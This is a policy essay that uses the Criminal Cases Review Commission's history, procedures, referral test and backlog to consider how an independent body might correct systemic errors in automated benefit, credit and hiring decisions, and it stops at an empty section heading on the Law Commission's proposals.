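# Designing independent review bodies to correct systemic errors in AI decisions

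## What is a post-conviction review body, and what would an AI equivalent do?

A review commission is a standing public body, separate from the courts and prosecutors, that investigates possible wrongful convictions after appeals have ended. It cannot overturn a conviction itself. If it finds good enough grounds, it refers the case to a court, which decides whether the conviction or sentence stands. England, Wales and Northern Ireland share one such body, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which has operated since 1997. The CCRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 1,841 applications and 45 referrals for the year.

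An AI equivalent would do a similar job for AI-driven decisions, meaning decisions about people that an automated system makes or largely determines, whether the system runs on fixed rules or on a model that has learned from data. Such a decision might stop a benefit, refuse a loan, raise an insurance premium, reject a job application or flag someone to the police. The body would take up these decisions once the ordinary ways of challenging them had run out, find out what went wrong, and send the faulty ones back to someone with the power to correct them. How it should work has to be inferred from the record of review commissions, known failures of automated systems and people's existing rights of redress. This inference is limited because convictions and automated decisions are only partly alike.

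### Trial, appeal and finality

In England and Wales, magistrates or district judges try less serious offences, and a judge and jury in the Crown Court try more serious ones. The Law Commission's *Criminal Appeals* (2025), a consultation paper from the independent body that recommends law reform to the government, reports that in the year to June 2024, magistrates' courts convicted 1,096,074 people and the Crown Court convicted another 53,537. Only a small minority appeal. Someone convicted in the Crown Court can appeal against the conviction only once, and has 28 days to ask the Court of Appeal for permission. After that, they also need an extension of time. Because the court treats a trial as the best way to establish facts, it usually reviews what happened at the trial rather than hearing the evidence again. It admits fresh evidence where the interests of justice call for it, and allows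 the appeal if it thinks the conviction is "unsafe".

After that, the principle of finality applies, which means a decision can no longer be challenged once the ordinary routes of appeal are used up or out of time. Finality is more than an administrative convenience, because the Law Commission argues that victims, the public and convicted people themselves should have some certainty that a case is over. But proof beyond reasonable doubt is not certainty, and evidence of a mistake can emerge decades after the 28 days. The Law Commission reports wide agreement that freeing an innocent person from a conviction matters more than finality, however late the grounds come to light. To address both concerns, a legal system needs a way to reopen cases after appeals have ended, but one narrow enough that most cases stay closed.

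The Birmingham Six had no post-conviction review body to turn to. They were serving sentences for murder after bombs exploded in Birmingham pubs in November 1974. They said that they had confessed because of police violence, but the trial judge ruled the confessions voluntary. When the men sued the police for assault, the Court of Appeal stopped the claim. Its 1980 ruling in *McIlkenny v Chief Constable of the West Midlands* held that relitigating an issue that a competent court had finally decided was, on its face, an abuse of process. Lord Denning, one of the judges, added that accepting that the officers had lied would open "such an appalling vista" that every sensible person would reject further legal action. According to The Irish Times' *`Appalling vista' observation stuck*, he may later have admitted that he was wrong about the six, saying that the police had "let us all down". The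 finality rule had worked as intended, and the men stayed in prison for another eleven years after the ruling.

### Why ministers lost the power to refer

From 1907, the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for the police and public order, could review a case after the courts had finished with it. The Ministry of Justice's *Triennial Review* (2013) describes the limits of this power. The minister could refer only the more serious cases to the Court of Appeal. The alternative was to recommend a royal pardon, which lifted the punishment but left the conviction standing.

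Opening a House of Lords debate, Lord Windlesham divided objections to the Home Office's handling of alleged wrongful convictions into principle and practicality (Hansard, 1993). The objection in principle was that a member of the government should not decide which court judgments deserved a second look. Douglas Hurd, a former Home Secretary, had told an official inquiry that whoever was responsible for law and order and the police should not also investigate miscarriages of justice. The practical objection was that of the 790 alleged wrongful convictions reported to the Home Office in 1992, only a handful got through what Windlesham called "a dense bureaucratic mesh".

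The first objection helps to explain the second. Ministers and officials held back because they knew they ought not to interfere with the courts. Sir John May, who inquired into the discredited convictions of the Maguire family, found that the Home Office responded to representations but never thought it proper to investigate on its own initiative. Jack Straw, then in opposition, read the passage to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1995). *Zander on the CCRC* quotes a similar finding by the body whose report led to the CCRC, that constitutional scruple had produced "a reluctance on the part of the Home Office to enquire deeply enough". When a case was reinvestigated, the work was often done by the same police force that had run the original investigation, according to JUSTICE (2019), a law reform organisation that had campaigned for an independent body since the 1960s. A prisoner's best hope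 was to interest a journalist, a solicitor or a Member of Parliament. Straw credited such people with first uncovering the worst cases, though Michael Howard, then Home Secretary, had already said that it took thorough police work to get the convictions quashed.

A parliamentary committee recommended an independent review body in 1982, but the government rejected the idea. The government changed its position because the case against the Birmingham Six collapsed. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions on 14 March 1991, after they had spent more than 16 years in prison, and the government announced a Royal Commission on Criminal Justice the same day, according to the Law Gazette. The commission, chaired by the sociologist Viscount Runciman, reported in July 1993. Parliament passed the Criminal Appeal Act in 1995, and the CCRC opened in 1997.

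The Royal Commission wanted the new body to be independent of the courts as well as of ministers, and people have disagreed ever since about what that meant. Zander, who sat on the commission, says it meant something fairly modest: the new body would investigate instead of the Court of Appeal, sit outside the court structure, and make no judicial decisions. Howard told the Commons that guilt and innocence were "properly for the courts to determine". So the 1995 Act took the minister's old job out of politics and kept investigation separate from judgment. An AI equivalent could keep the two separate as well, but it would often be unclear who should receive the case when it goes back, a problem Parliament did not have in 1995.

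### One benefit decision, three kinds of error

In an invented case, Dana works in a warehouse and receives a housing benefit that stops in any month when she earns more than £1,200. Her employer reports her wages to the benefit agency. Software adds them up and, in May, stops her payment without any official looking at the file.

If a payroll clerk typed £1,950 instead of £950, that would be a one-off mistake. It would affect one person, whose payslip would be enough to prove it.

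Or perhaps every figure in her file is accurate. Dana earns £900 every four weeks, which averages £975 a month, well under the limit. But four-weekly pay means thirteen paydays a year, so one month has two. Suppose the law counts wages in the month she did the work, but the programmers wrote the software to count them in the month she was paid. In May she is paid twice, so the software counts £1,800 and stops her benefit. It does the same once a year to everyone in the country on four-weekly pay. This is a systemic error, meaning an error that one shared cause, such as a faulty rule, dataset or model, repeats across many decisions. Nobody could find it from Dana's file alone. Someone would have to compare the code with the law, or notice the same thing happening to other people.

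If instead the law itself counted wages by the date of payment, and the legislators knew how that would affect people on four-weekly pay, the software would be correct and Dana would be subject to a bad policy, correctly applied. A review body might report the effect to the legislature, but it would have no error to refer. The distinction between an error and a bad policy is not always clear, because a court may find that the policy is itself unlawful. Dana would see the same letter and the same £1,800 in either case, so neither she nor a reviewer who had only her file could tell whether the software or the law was at fault.

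Learned models complicate this. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes a decider who wants to know a hidden fact about someone, such as whether a borrower will repay, but can see only certain features of that person, x. The decider acts when the probability of the hidden fact given those features, p(x), exceeds a chosen threshold, τ. In practice, the decider has only a model's estimate of p(x) and a stored record of x, and either can be wrong.

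Suppose the agency stops Dana's benefit because a model puts her chance of fraud above 80%. A mistyped wage is an error in the record. Skewed training data causes an error in the estimate, which affects everyone the model scores. The 80% threshold is a matter of policy. Even a perfect model would wrong some people, because about 15 of every 100 claimants with a true fraud probability of 85% are honest. In the paper's terms, the decisions about those 15 are "epistemically correct", because the features warranted them, and "normatively incorrect", because the claimants did nothing wrong. These decisions do not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of error. It is probably most workable to treat each one as an individual mistake that can be corrected on individual evidence, and the threshold as a policy choice, though an agency that sets its threshold too low will make many such mistakes.

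Dana could contest the decision, which means challenging it as wrong, by arguing that she never earned £1,800 in May and asking for the payment back. She could also seek recourse, which means changing her circumstances to get a different result next time, by asking her employer to pay her monthly. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that research on explaining AI systems has mostly focused on recourse. They suspect this is partly because deciders have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use against them. Recourse would stop Dana from losing another payment to the four-weekly fault, but she would still be short of May's money, and the fault would stay in the software for everyone else. This is why a review body has to focus on contestation.

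### How far the comparison with convictions holds

Dana, like a prisoner protesting his innocence, faces a far more powerful organisation that holds the evidence and has reasons not to re-examine the case. The Law Commission recounts that when the Court of Appeal quashed Andrew Malkinson's rape convictions in 2023, after he had served 17 years, one ground was the failure to disclose a photograph that undermined the victim's identification of him. In Dana's case, the undisclosed evidence is a few lines of code.

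Neither of them is likely to have a lawyer. JUSTICE reported in 2019 that the share of CCRC applicants with legal representation had dropped to a quarter, and cited research that found representation was decisive in almost 40% of the cases referred between 2005 and 2007. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over one month's housing benefit. Finality is a problem for Dana too. If she has a month to ask for a reconsideration and the pattern emerges only after two years, her deadline will have passed before anyone could have told her what to argue.

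The number of cases weakens the comparison. Suppose the fault affects 200,000 claimants on four-weekly pay in one year. The CCRC completed 1,463 cases in the year to March 2026, at a net cost of roughly £7,200 each, based on figures in its report. At that pace, it would need about 137 years to review all the claimants' cases, and it would spend far more on each than the claimant had lost.

However, shared causes can make AI errors easier to correct than wrongful convictions. Convictions tend to go wrong for separate reasons, each involving different witnesses and laboratory tests, whereas one software repair and one repayment order could settle all 200,000 benefit cases. The criminal courts once faced a similar situation, when hundreds of Post Office prosecutions relied on shortfalls reported by the Horizon accounting software. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of those convictions by statute.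 An AI review body that took its cases strictly one at a time would lose the main advantage of dealing with a systemic error, which is that many cases can be corrected together.

The quality of the first decision also matters. A jury gives no reasons, but much of the respect for the finality of its verdict comes from the fact that it heard evidence in open court and argument from both sides. The CCRC's threshold for a referral is also based on an earlier hearing, since it normally requires some argument or evidence that the courts have not already considered. Nobody considered any evidence or argument in Dana's case, so anything she said would be new and a novelty requirement would filter out nothing. The case for holding her to the original decision is therefore weaker than the case for holding a defendant to a verdict. The agency still has a fair interest in closing cases to limit its costs,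 but that does not mean the first decision deserves deference.

An AI review body would have most difficulty with decisions made by private organisations. The Ministry of Justice explains that an appeal court must hear any case the CCRC refers. When a company's software rejects a job applicant, there may be no appeal to exhaust and no court to receive a referral, so the rejection is in effect final. Evidence is also harder to obtain. The CCRC can demand material from any public body but must ask a court for material held by a private one. An AI case may involve two private organisations, the deployer, which uses the system to decide about people, and the provider, which built it and may be the only one that understands it. Even if a challenge succeeds, the remedy is unclear. An innocent prisoner is entitled to have the conviction quashed, but a wrongly rejected applicant is not obviously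 entitled to a job that someone else now has.

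## How does a review commission handle its cases?

In the year to March 2026, the CCRC closed more than half of its cases without a full investigation. A hypothetical application shows at what stage it makes that decision. Marcus is serving nine years for a street robbery. The Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal, and he has no lawyer. He writes to the CCRC from prison to say that he was placing a bet in a shop across town at the time of the robbery, and that the betting company's records would prove it.

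### From application to court

The steps come from the CCRC's *Case Review Process* (2026), its current policy for caseworkers. A casework administrator gives Marcus's application a reference number and checks that the CCRC has the legal power to take it. The application must concern a criminal case from England, Wales, Northern Ireland or a military court. No appeal can be under way, and the time limit for appealing must have passed. If the application fails any check, the CCRC writes to explain why and closes the case.

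The administrator also checks whether the applicant has appealed or applied before. If Marcus had never tried to appeal, a case review manager, the CCRC's term for its investigators, would look for exceptional circumstances that might excuse him. If the CCRC had already turned him down, the manager would look for a new issue, or for scientific or legal developments since the last review. If the manager found nothing in either case, they would draft a refusal and pass it to a commissioner, one of the public appointees who make the CCRC's decisions. But Marcus has tried to appeal and this is his first application, so he moves on to screening.

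A group leader, who supervises a team of case review managers, screens the case. The group leader summarises it, suggests lines of enquiry, arranges for public bodies to preserve material, and estimates the work involved. A type 1 case should take up to three days, a type 2 up to ten, a type 3 up to thirty, and a type 4 longer. Marcus's case might be a type 2. After screening, it joins a queue, roughly in order of arrival, though the CCRC gives higher priority to people in prison, applicants who may die before a decision, and cases where evidence may deteriorate.

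Once a case review manager has the file, they read the trial papers and may interview Marcus, question witnesses or commission forensic tests. Marcus can suggest enquiries but cannot insist on them. The CCRC follows guidance from the Supreme Court, which held in 2014 that the CCRC need not wait for signs that a conviction will be overturned before making enquiries, but should not "indulge the merely speculative". Under that guidance, the manager could easily justify asking a betting company for one afternoon's records, but probably not asking the police for every robbery file in the city in the hope of finding another suspect.

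At the end, the manager drafts a statement of reasons, which sets out the issues, the investigation and the proposed decision. The CCRC can refer a conviction only if there is a real possibility that the court would not uphold it. Critics have long disputed this "real possibility test". There must also be evidence or argument that nobody raised in the earlier proceedings, and the applicant must already have appealed or been refused permission to appeal. The CCRC can waive these last two conditions in exceptional circumstances, but not the real possibility test.

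It takes three commissioners to refer a case and only one to refuse it. If a refusal is provisional, Marcus gets 20 working days to respond, or up to 40 if the case is complex. He can apply again later or ask the Administrative Court to review the refusal, but according to the CCRC, that court has not given permission for any such claim in six years. A wrong refusal may therefore never be looked at again, whereas judges can dismiss a weak referral, so the extra commissioners guard against the less serious mistake. Letting one commissioner refuse a case saves work, because refusals outnumber referrals by about thirty to one. As a compromise, an AI review body could have a second person check a sample of its refusals.

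If the three commissioners agree to refer Marcus's conviction, it goes to the Court of Appeal. If magistrates had convicted him, it would go to the Crown Court instead.

### What the CCRC can demand

The CCRC's main powers come from the Criminal Appeal Act 1995:

- **Sections 9 to 13:** refer a conviction or sentence to an appeal court if it passes the real possibility test.
- **Section 17:** obtain material from any public body.
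- **Section 18A:** ask the Crown Court to order a private company or person to give access to material.
- **Section 19:** require the appointment of an investigating officer to make enquiries.
- **Section 21:** take any other steps that would help, such as obtaining statements, opinions and expert reports.

In Marcus's case, section 17 would cover the police file. The CCRC's *Power to Obtain Material from Public Bodies (s.17)* (2025) lists police forces, prosecutors, the security services, government departments, local authorities, courts and prisons among the bodies that must comply with a reasonable request.

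The betting company's records are harder to get. The CCRC had no equivalent power over private bodies for its first 19 years, until Parliament added section 18A in 2016. Even now it usually asks for voluntary disclosure before going to court, according to the CCRC's *Power to Obtain Material from Private Bodies and Individuals s.18A* (2025). HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate (HMCPSI), which normally inspects prosecutors, examined the CCRC's work in early 2026 at the invitation of the CCRC's chair. In HMCPSI's *Criminal Cases Review Commission casework* (2026), the inspectors report hearing that the CCRC had applied for a court order only once, which surprised them given how long it often waited for material.

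The investigating officer appointed under section 19 can come from the police force that ran the original investigation, as the CCRC's *Power to Appoint an Investigating Officer (s.19)* (2025) confirms. JUSTICE had criticised the same practice under the Home Office. The CCRC can choose someone from elsewhere, but the Act does not require it to.

### What the figures for 2025–26 measure

The CCRC received a record 1,841 applications in the year to March 2026. Most came from people convicted in the Crown Court, and 367 came from people convicted by magistrates in England and Wales. The CCRC completed 1,463 cases, 798 at triage and 665 after a detailed review. The appeal courts decided 28 referrals, most of them from earlier years, and allowed 22 of those appeals.

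The commission referred 45 cases, or 3.1% of all the cases it completed and 6.8% of those it reviewed in detail. The courts decided 28 of the resulting appeals, and 22 (79%) succeeded.

None of these figures measures how often courts convict the wrong person. To estimate that, a researcher would need a representative sample of convictions and a reliable way to identify the mistaken ones. The CCRC's applicants are not representative, because they choose to apply. Fewer than 2,000 people apply each year, out of more than a million convicted. Some people who don't apply may have good cases. Vera Baird, the CCRC's chair, suspects that women serving short sentences are less likely than others to appeal, even though an unjust conviction can affect them for life.

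The outcomes do not reliably separate the innocent from the guilty either. Marcus could be innocent and still fail because the betting company had deleted its records. Andrew Malkinson was innocent, and the CCRC refused him twice before it referred his case. The Court of Appeal can also quash a conviction as unsafe without proof of innocence. Seven of the 22 successful appeals concerned only the sentence, so only 15 overturned a conviction.

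The success rate mainly measures how well the CCRC predicts what the courts will do. The CCRC could push the rate towards 100% by referring only near-certain cases, but more innocent people would then never get a hearing. A rate of 79% could therefore reflect either good judgment or excessive caution.

Between April 1997 and September 2024, the CCRC completed 31,219 cases and referred 848, or 2.7%, according to its *Facts and figures*. Of the 832 referrals that had reached an outcome, 590, or 71%, succeeded. By both measures, 2025–26 was slightly better than average. But the yearly numbers vary widely, which is another reason to treat a single year's figures with care. The CCRC made only 12 referrals in 2016–17 and 19 in 2017–18, against an average of 33 a year until then, according to *Miscarriage watchdog blames drop in referrals on ‘low success rate’*, an article in the online law magazine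 The Justice Gap. Referrals rose from 12 in 2016–17 to 45 in 2025–26, but the number of wrongly convicted people among the applicants can hardly have almost quadrupled.

The CCRC offered several explanations for the years with few referrals, including that it had been losing more often in court. Its success rate, which had ranged from 61% to 77% in the decade to 2015, fell to 53% and then 46%. The CCRC acknowledged that a low success rate might affect how it judged whether later cases had a real possibility of success. So when judges become stricter, the CCRC may refer fewer people, and its success rate may then recover without anyone being better off.

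It also pointed to a shortage of lawyers and the lack of a major new theme, meaning a shared problem that produces many similar cases. A few such problems can determine whether a year's referral total looks good or bad. Eight of the 19 referrals in 2017–18 concerned asylum seekers convicted of entering the country with false documents. In January 2026, the CCRC referred ten cases in three days, five involving indefinite prison sentences and five involving convictions for conspiracy to defraud. Without those ten, the year's total would have been 35.

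### How the backlog grew

In 2025–26, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) received 378 more applications than it completed, and its open cases rose by 379, from 1,137 to 1,516. It passed 1,011 cases for full investigation but completed only 665 reviews, so nearly all of the growth, 346 cases, came after triage.

| | Target | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | none | 1,629 | 1,541 | 1,841 |
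| Referrals | none | 25 | 31 | 45 |
| All cases closed within 12 months | 85% | 86.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Review cases closed within 12 months | 70% | 67.6% | 61.5% | 49.4% |
| Average length of a review | 36 weeks | 35.1 weeks | 44.4 weeks | 46.3 weeks |
| Cases under review for two years or more | 40 | 97 | 113 | 101 |

The targets have become easier as well. In 2017–18 the CCRC aimed to reach a first decision within 28 weeks of starting a review. By 2021 the target was 30 weeks, according to an earlier version of the CCRC's *Facts and figures*, and it is now 36.

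People also wait longer than the count of 101 old cases suggests, because the two years start only when a case review manager receives the file. Two men whose murder convictions the CCRC referred in July 2025 have case numbers from 2017. The number of old cases has risen from 43 in 2020, according to The Justice Gap's *Record number of CCRC applications* (2026), and some observers worry that the CCRC has been "parking" its difficult cases. The magazine also criticises the targets because almost all of them reward closing cases on time rather than the quality of the work.

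Most of the delay is time a case spends waiting to be worked on. In March 2026, type 2 cases, which should each need at most ten days of work, averaged 322.5 days at the review stage. HMCPSI found that each full-time case review manager typically had 28 to 36 cases. For the mix of case types open in March, the upper estimates average almost ten days of work per case, so one manager could be holding 270 to 350 days of work, compared with about 220 days in a working year. The true figure may be lower, but nobody knows because the CCRC does not record how many days of work each case takes.

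### Why cases wait

A shortage of staff is unlikely to be the only reason the CCRC's reviews have become considerably slower. The CCRC's explanation is that applications have grown faster than its staff. This was true in the past year, when applications rose by 19.5% and the number of staff rose by four, to 128. But between 2022–23 and 2025–26, applications rose by 29%, which is not much faster than the CCRC's casework capacity, which grew by more than a quarter between April 2023 and January 2026. New investigators take time to train, which may explain some of the slowdown.

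Many applications arrive too early. In 2025–26, 41.2% of applicants had not used up the normal appeal process. The CCRC complains that these people "could, and should" have appealed directly, but the no-appeal cases it examined more closely included 189 from people who had pleaded guilty before magistrates and so had no ordinary right to appeal against conviction. Even in a hopeless no-appeal case, a case review manager must look for exceptional circumstances and draft reasons, and a commissioner must decide. HMCPSI looked at 27 no-appeal cases and found exceptional circumstances in seven, most often mental ill health that prevented the applicant from appealing without help. An AI review body that required people to try other routes first would have to do similar checks, and could not safely automate all of them.

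Fewer than 7% of applicants had a lawyer in 2025–26. The historical norm was 30%, according to the Law Gazette. A good lawyer helps both the CCRC and the client by submitting a focused application and explaining the eventual decision. Researchers at the University of Warwick found in 2008 that 82% of represented applicants got past the first screening, compared with 50% of the rest. Some of that gap is probably because lawyers choose stronger cases, so it does not show how much difference a lawyer makes. The CCRC is now testing an early conversation with unrepresented applicants, so that an investigator can find out what someone like Marcus is claiming before basing a review on a badly written form.

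The inspectors attributed the delays mainly to material not arriving. The CCRC has had a formal procedure for chasing public bodies since January 2024. Staff should send reminders after ten and twenty working days, warn of formal action after forty, and involve the legal team five days after that. HMCPSI found no warning letter in any of the 60 files it examined. Instead, staff sent another email and marked the task as complete, so a case review manager might return to a file weeks later and find that nothing else had been done. When one case did reach the legal team, the team advised sending another email. The CCRC has strong powers to demand evidence from public bodies, but these files suggest that they achieve little unless someone is prepared to enforce them.

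Investigators also caused some of the delay by pursuing enquiries that could not change the result. In one case, a man had been convicted of rape, and the complainant later told the police that significant parts of her trial evidence had been wrong. Prosecutors dropped a case against a second suspect, which rested on materially the same evidence. HMCPSI thought the CCRC could have referred the man's conviction at that point. Instead, the CCRC requested the papers on the second suspect and the local authority's records on the complainant, which took a long time to obtain. When the appeal reached court, the prosecution did not oppose it.

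This criticism needs some caution. An enquiry can look pointless simply because it found nothing, and the CCRC failed Malkinson by making too few. The inspectors' sample contained only six type 3 cases and no type 4 cases, so it is weak evidence of how much investigation the hardest cases need. HMCPSI proposes that each review have a written strategy explaining what its enquiries are meant to establish, which is more modest than simply doing less.

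Other delays came from the way the CCRC organised its work. Group leaders waited until the last working day of the month to hand cases to investigators, even if they had finished screening weeks earlier. Some leaders had already written a thorough analysis showing that a case could not succeed, but an investigator still had to read everything again and reach the same conclusion. HMCPSI recommended sending these cases straight to a commissioner. In March 2026, 152 cases had gone at least 60 days without an update.

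Cases also queued at the end of the process, because the CCRC had too few commissioners to decide them. It had ten in July 2025 (CCRC, 2025). Recruitment took longer than expected, and six new commissioners started only in April 2026. Commissioners now receive a daily fee instead of the full-time salaries they once had, and HMCPSI noted that this change had made them less involved in reviews.

The CCRC's funding has begun to increase. Its net expenditure rose from £9.0 million to £10.6 million in 2025–26, although a one-off accounting credit had reduced the earlier figure by £0.6 million. Part of the increase paid for a programme to look for new forensic evidence in old cases. The Ministry of Justice, which funds the CCRC, has raised the commission's main budget from £10.1 million to £11.3 million for 2026–27. The CCRC is using a small dedicated team to triage no-appeal cases, hiring more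 case review managers, and trying out paralegals to support them. It is too early to tell whether these changes will reduce the backlog.

The CCRC's backlog was even larger soon after it opened than it is now. In its first year it received 1,383 applications, including 248 that the Home Office and the Northern Ireland Office handed over, and decided only 311, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard (2001)). By March 1999 it had 1,620 cases outstanding. The number fell the following year, when applications dropped to 774 and the CCRC completed 1,010 cases. An AI review body would probably face the same early rush if it accepted old decisions, because everyone who had run out of other options in earlier years could apply on the day it opened.

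## On what test is a conviction reopened, and who decides?

When the commissioners finally read Marcus's file, the real possibility test requires them to predict what the Court of Appeal would do with his case, not to decide whether he robbed anyone. Many of the CCRC's critics blame this test for the commission's failures, and review commissions elsewhere use different tests.

### Predicting the judges

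Suppose the betting company has kept its records, and they show a bet on Marcus's account, from a terminal in the shop, four minutes after the robbery. The evidence counts as new because nobody raised it at his trial or when he applied to appeal. The commissioners must next predict whether the judges would admit it. The Law Commission explains that judges must consider whether fresh evidence seems believable, whether it might justify allowing the appeal, whether it would have been admissible at the trial, and whether there is a reasonable explanation for why it wasn't presented then. The last point could hurt Marcus, because his lawyer could have asked for the records before the trial but didn't.

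If the commissioners expect the judges to look at the records, they must also predict whether the judges would then find the conviction unsafe. Someone else might have used Marcus's account. Judges sometimes ask how fresh evidence might have affected the jury, and sometimes rely on their own view of it. APPEAL's *Rapid Redress* (2023), a submission to the Law Commission from the non-profit law practice that represented Andrew Malkinson, criticises the approach for varying from one panel of judges to the next. The CCRC cannot know which panel would hear Marcus's appeal.

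In a 1999 ruling, Lord Bingham said that a "real possibility" had to be more than an outside chance but "may be less than a probability". No court has put a percentage on it. Suppose the commissioners think there is a 60% chance that the judges would admit the betting records and, if they did, a 60% chance that they would quash the conviction. Marcus's chance of having his conviction quashed is then 36%. A commissioner who followed Lord Bingham could refer the case, but one who had come to think of the test as "more likely than not" would refuse.

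People appealing for the first time face an easier test. A single judge gives them permission if their appeal is "arguable", and APPEAL sees no logical reason for the CCRC to apply a stricter test. One reason is that a referral skips the permission stage and obliges the court to hold a full appeal, and most people whom the CCRC can refer have already had a chance to pass the easier test. That reason does not fully apply to Marcus, who has never had that chance with the betting records because no judge has seen them.

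### The case against prediction

The Westminster Commission on Miscarriages of Justice, an inquiry set up by a cross-party group of parliamentarians, criticised the test in 2021. It thought that a "real possibility" could easily come to mean a probability in practice. It also thought that the test made the CCRC too deferential, because staff were trying to predict the judges' decisions instead of reaching an independent view. Carolyn Hoyle and Mai Sato's 2019 book on the CCRC, which APPEAL quotes, similarly described "a cultural imperative to keep in favour with the Court of Appeal" that seemed to go beyond what the law required.

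The CCRC denies this, and told the Westminster Commission that it gives applicants the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. APPEAL replies that the courts have allowed more than 70% of the appeals the CCRC has referred since 1997, and 89% in 2022–23, when the CCRC referred fewer than 2% of cases. APPEAL argues that if the CCRC referred borderline cases, more of those appeals would fail.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because an average success rate doesn't show how strong a case must be before the CCRC refers it. Suppose it refers 100 cases. Sixty are strong, each with a 90% chance of success, and forty are borderline, each with a 40% chance. About 54 of the strong cases and 16 of the borderline ones would succeed. The overall success rate would be 70%, even though the CCRC had referred 40 cases that it thought would probably fail. To find out how cautious the CCRC is, a researcher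 would need to know how often its weakest referrals succeed.

A batch of similar cases can also distort the average success rate. By APPEAL's count, Post Office prosecutions accounted for at least 54 of the 105 convictions and sentences that courts overturned after CCRC referrals in the three years to March 2023. After the first large group of those appeals succeeded in 2021, the outcomes of later ones were easier to predict, so they would have raised the success rate however cautious the CCRC was about other cases.

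Critics also say that prediction narrows investigations. Before making an enquiry, the CCRC considers whether there is a real prospect that it might produce something capable of affecting the safety of the conviction. APPEAL points out that the Criminal Appeal Act 1995 sets a lower bar for obtaining police files, since the CCRC need only think that the material may assist it and that the request is reasonable. The stricter policy is a particular problem when the police have withheld evidence, because applicants can rarely say what is in a file they have not seen.

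One of APPEAL's clients was serving a sentence for murder. DNA on a spent shotgun cartridge found beside the victim matched neither him nor his co-defendant. APPEAL asked the CCRC to check the DNA against the national database. The CCRC refused because a match would prove only that the person had touched the cartridge at some point. That was true, but a match could also have given investigators a new suspect. A former commissioner told the Westminster Commission that staff tended to ask "so what" when they should have asked "what if".

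It is harder to show that the real possibility test caused this. The test governs referrals and does not stop the CCRC from checking a database. The CCRC could adopt a more generous policy on enquiries without any change in the law. Still, someone who must eventually persuade a panel of judges may well lose interest in evidence that is merely intriguing. The Law Commission said it had received "persuasive evidence" that the test could have this effect. APPEAL itself does not think a new test would be enough, and wants Parliament to require the CCRC to pursue all reasonable lines of enquiry, as the police must.

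The hardest objection to answer is that the CCRC cannot refer an error that the court is unwilling to correct, even if the CCRC is sure that there was one. This happened on a large scale with joint enterprise, the law on crimes that people commit together. For decades, if two people broke into a house and one of them stabbed the owner to death, a court could convict the other of murder if he had merely foreseen that his partner might do such a thing. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, and that someone in his position is guilty of murder only if he intended such a thing, at least conditionally.

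The ruling did not reopen the old cases. Someone convicted under the mistaken rule who appeals out of time must also show a "substantial injustice". The Law Commission reported in 2025 that only two such appeals had succeeded since the ruling. It gives two reasons for the court's difficulty. The first is that reopening every case could produce an unmanageable number of appeals. The second is that prosecutors had rarely relied on foresight alone, so it is seldom clear whether the mistake affected the verdict. Because of the second reason, the two successes do not prove that the court is too strict. The first, however, has no bearing on whether any particular person was wrongly convicted. The CCRC must consider both reasons when it predicts whether an appeal would succeed, because the court considers both.

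Dana's benefit agency could make the same argument about numbers. If one fault had cost 200,000 people money, the agency might resist reopening any of their cases for fear of having to reopen them all. A review body that had to predict the agency's response would be less useful the more people the fault had affected.

### Is the test or the court to blame?

Graham Zellick, who chaired the CCRC for five years from 2003, maintains in *The test for referral* (Zellick, 2025) that the test was never among the organisation's problems, though he had to defend it from almost his first day. According to The Justice Gap's *Former CCRC chair says problem isn’t controversial referral test*, he called the proposal to replace it "a distraction" and said it was absurd to claim that the test had created a culture of deference. He blames the CCRC's recent troubles on its budget, the role of its chair, the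 terms on which commissioners serve, and remote working.

Zellick mainly criticises the Court of Appeal, which he calls "an uneven tribunal" because many of its judges have little experience of criminal law. He is particularly concerned about "lurking doubt" cases, where there is no fresh evidence but something about the conviction still seems wrong. The court can quash such convictions but, in Zellick's view, has almost stopped doing so. If so, a CCRC with a more generous test could refer more of these cases, but the judges would still dismiss them.

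The Law Commission and Zellick read the Malkinson case differently. Chris Henley KC, the barrister who reviewed the CCRC's handling of it, found that staff had paid too much attention to the court's reasons for dismissing Malkinson's first appeal, even though the judges had no DNA evidence when they heard it. The Law Commission mentions this finding in its case for a new test. Zellick says the CCRC failed because it did not understand the law or the significance of the new DNA evidence, and that the test played no part.

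Zellick is right that the test did not require the CCRC to turn Malkinson down. A competent prediction of the court's decision might well have favoured him, although the court had more evidence in 2023 than the CCRC had when it first refused him. But the job of predicting a court might lead people to study its old reasons too closely. A single case cannot show whether the staff would have done better under another test.

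Zellick's criticism of the court also partly supports the CCRC's critics. If the court's standard for quashing convictions is too strict, a commission that accurately predicts its decisions will refer too few cases. Parliament could then have good reasons to change both the test and the court.

Colin Norris's case shows that a referral achieves little if the judges are unconvinced. Norris, a nurse, is serving at least 30 years for murdering four elderly patients and trying to kill a fifth with insulin. Prosecutors argued that so many episodes of low blood sugar were very unlikely to be chance. Expert witnesses have since argued that such episodes can occur naturally in frail patients. The Justice Gap's *‘Kafkaesque’: Colin Norris’s legal team on Court of Appeal* reports that Norris applied in 2011 to the CCRC, which referred his case in 2021. The court dismissed the appeal in June 2025.

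His lawyers say the judges ignored important arguments. The prosecution's experts said the four deaths differed medically from naturally occurring cases, partly because the patients' blood sugar kept falling after they received glucose. Outsiders cannot tell whether the court wrongly kept an innocent man in prison or correctly rejected a weak referral, but at least the judges had to hear the evidence in public and publish their reasons. When the CCRC decides a case has no real possibility of success, it sends the applicant a private letter, so outsiders cannot see whether the court would have been wrong to reject it.

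But a failed referral takes court time away from other appeals, and it may put victims' families through the case again and leave prisoners waiting years for a hearing they were likely to lose. A commission that entirely ignored how the judges were likely to rule would often cause these problems, so even reformers might want it to give the likely ruling some weight.

### What the Law Commission has proposed

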